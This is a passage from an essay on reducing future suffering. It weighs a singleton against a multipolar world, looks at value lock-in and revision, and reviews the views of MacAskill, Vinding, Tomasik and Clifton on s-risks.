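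Suppose that each of ten groups has a 10% chance of caring enough about suffering to bargain over it, and that the groups' values are independent. The chance that at least one cares is 65%. If one group can secure full protection for victims by bargaining, that chance is well above the 42% threshold. A single dictator with the same 10% chance would be far below it, and expected suffering would be about 90. So two singletons made up of people with the same values could have opposite effects, depending on how they divided power.

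The advantage is smaller if the bargain is only partly successful. If a single concerned group could reduce suffering from 100 to 40, expected suffering would be about 61, slightly worse than in the multipolar world. The advantage also depends on at least one party to the bargain caring about the suffering. The animals and digital minds would have nothing to offer, and an indifferent group could demand large concessions in return for restraint, or threaten to cause more suffering. A secure central authority could forbid such threats if it wanted to.

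### Staying open to revision

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state in which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be, rather than committing now to a particular vision of the future. He thinks this would probably mean that the risk of permanent catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish, many futures remain possible and people make major decisions through careful reflection. A singleton with these features could discover that it had been wrong about animals or digital minds and change its views.

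If a singleton stays open to changing its values, however, the washing-out objection applies again. Suppose that a singleton concerned about suffering has a 1% chance each century of becoming indifferent, and that an indifferent one has the same chance of becoming concerned. The difference its starting values make then shrinks by 2% a century. About 13% of it remains after 10,000 years and practically nothing after 100,000. Altruists who worked early on to make the singleton concerned would therefore have mostly affected its first few thousand years.

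The long-run outcome depends on whether revisions lead more often to concern or to indifference. If indifferent singletons became concerned three times as often as concerned ones became indifferent, the singleton would eventually be concerned 75% of the time, and average suffering in the example would be about 29. If the ratio were reversed, the average would be about 76. In the long run, an open singleton is better than the multipolar world in the example only if it is concerned more than about 42% of the time. Evenly balanced revisions would be enough, since average suffering would then be 52.5. Even if careful reflection led everyone to the same values, as some people assume, this would help victims only if those values included concern for them.

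Early work could still have a lasting effect on how the singleton revises its values. MacAskill counts values that contain a recipe for their own revision among those that might persist. Altruists could try to influence that recipe, for example by making it easy to extend protection to a new kind of mind and hard to withdraw it, or by requiring someone to argue the case for beings who can't argue it themselves. In the example, this would change the ratio, and with it the average for as long as the recipe lasted. But the recipe would have to be stable, so altruists would still need the techniques for locking in values, and an indifferent founder could use the same techniques to fix a recipe that left out animals.

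Openness also needs people, or other beings, who might disagree. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science progresses mainly because older generations die and newer ones hold better views. If moral progress works the same way, people who live forever and design their successors' beliefs might end it without intending to. Each generation would approve of the values it was given, including any indifference to suffering that its designers shared.

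Powerful people have a strong motive to lock in their values early. MacAskill points out that leaving values open might look morally reckless, because a fascist regime could take over later. Altruists who had won over a singleton would face the same temptation. Locking in concern for suffering might prevent an enormous amount of it, but would also lock in any mistake they had made about which beings suffer. If they left the singleton's values open, their opponents would keep trying to change them.

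### Suffering-focused authors who doubt the approach

Some people who want to reduce future suffering think the singleton is the wrong focus. Vinding (2022), in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, accepts for the sake of argument that AI will dominate the future, but denies that this makes a sudden takeover by a single system likely, or that altruists should concentrate on that scenario. He agrees with Hanson that growth spread across a whole economy of machines is considerably more likely than growth concentrated in one system.

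Defenders of a focus on singletons can answer that influence over the one system that takes power would matter so much that it is worth pursuing even if such a system is unlikely. Vinding replies that altruists would have to identify the system in advance and could easily pick the wrong one. If ten projects are equally likely to produce it, and an altruist completely wins over one of them, there is a 90% chance that the work is wasted. Changing a law or a social norm so that each of the ten became 10 percentage points more likely to be concerned about suffering would achieve the same on average, without having to guess the winner. Vinding gives institutions and values as examples of such influences, since both affect many agents at once.

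He also thinks that values could lock in slowly, over decades or centuries. Altruists might then have a better chance of success and a lower risk of causing accidental harm than in a sudden takeover. He therefore favours building up a movement and money to use later, when people know more, and improving the conditions in which AI develops, including diplomatic relations and collective wisdom. But the movement would still have to keep its own values until it spends those resources, which is the problem that the singleton was supposed to solve.

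In other posts on his website, Vinding argues that a single dominant system may seem likelier than it is because it is easy to imagine. Humans evolved in small egalitarian groups, so they may be especially alert to any individual who might seize power. People in Western countries also tend to credit inventions to lone geniuses, although most innovation consists of many small contributions. And people tend to treat the most plausible of several possibilities as certain. If they give three scenarios probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, they often plan only for the first, although the other two together are just as likely. He presents the first two biases as reasons to be more sceptical of a sudden takeover, but not to dismiss it.

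Some of his evidence against rapid growth has aged badly. He wrote that growth in computing power for the largest AI training runs seemed to have stopped after 2018, but it has since continued rapidly. His point that progress is spread among many contributors has held up better, since the top companies have only short leads over one another.

Vinding gives another reason for working on values, one that does not depend on a singleton. Technology may be heading towards the same physical limits whoever develops it, and computing could reach them within about 250 years at the growth rates he assumes. Values and institutions could still differ greatly once technology is as good as it can be, so he thinks there may be more to gain by influencing them than by influencing technology. This partly conflicts with Buhler's argument that competition would select values too. Vinding accepts that competition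 would put some pressure on values but expects it to be weaker than the pressure on technology.

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) prefers to bargain with people who want different things. He expects space settlement to increase suffering, but acknowledges that many people care a great deal about humanity's survival and spread. He therefore suggests that people who want to reduce suffering let others pursue settlement in exchange for stronger safeguards against suffering, and work on making such a future more humane instead of on whether it happens. Similarly, people who expect a singleton to be indifferent to suffering could agree not to oppose it if its founders accepted a ban on the worst suffering. They would benefit more from the ban than from a small chance of preventing the singleton.

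All these strategies assume that altruists can tell which actions reduce suffering. In the post *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025), Jesse Clifton, who was stepping down as the Center's executive director, wrote that he had become increasingly convinced that "we are clueless about the sign" of work to reduce s-risks, measured by expected total suffering. This doubt is more basic than uncertainty about whether a singleton would be concerned. Someone who accepts it cannot say whether a campaign for animals or digital minds would raise or lower the chance of a concerned singleton, so the 42% threshold gives no guidance. A commenter on the announcement returns to the washing-out objection, holding that the first 100 years alone give a good approximation of an action's effects. MacAskill reports that many people who work on s-risks have concluded that they are clueless.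 Partly because such risks are hard to reduce, he currently suspects that making good futures better is generally a higher priority, though he is far from certain.
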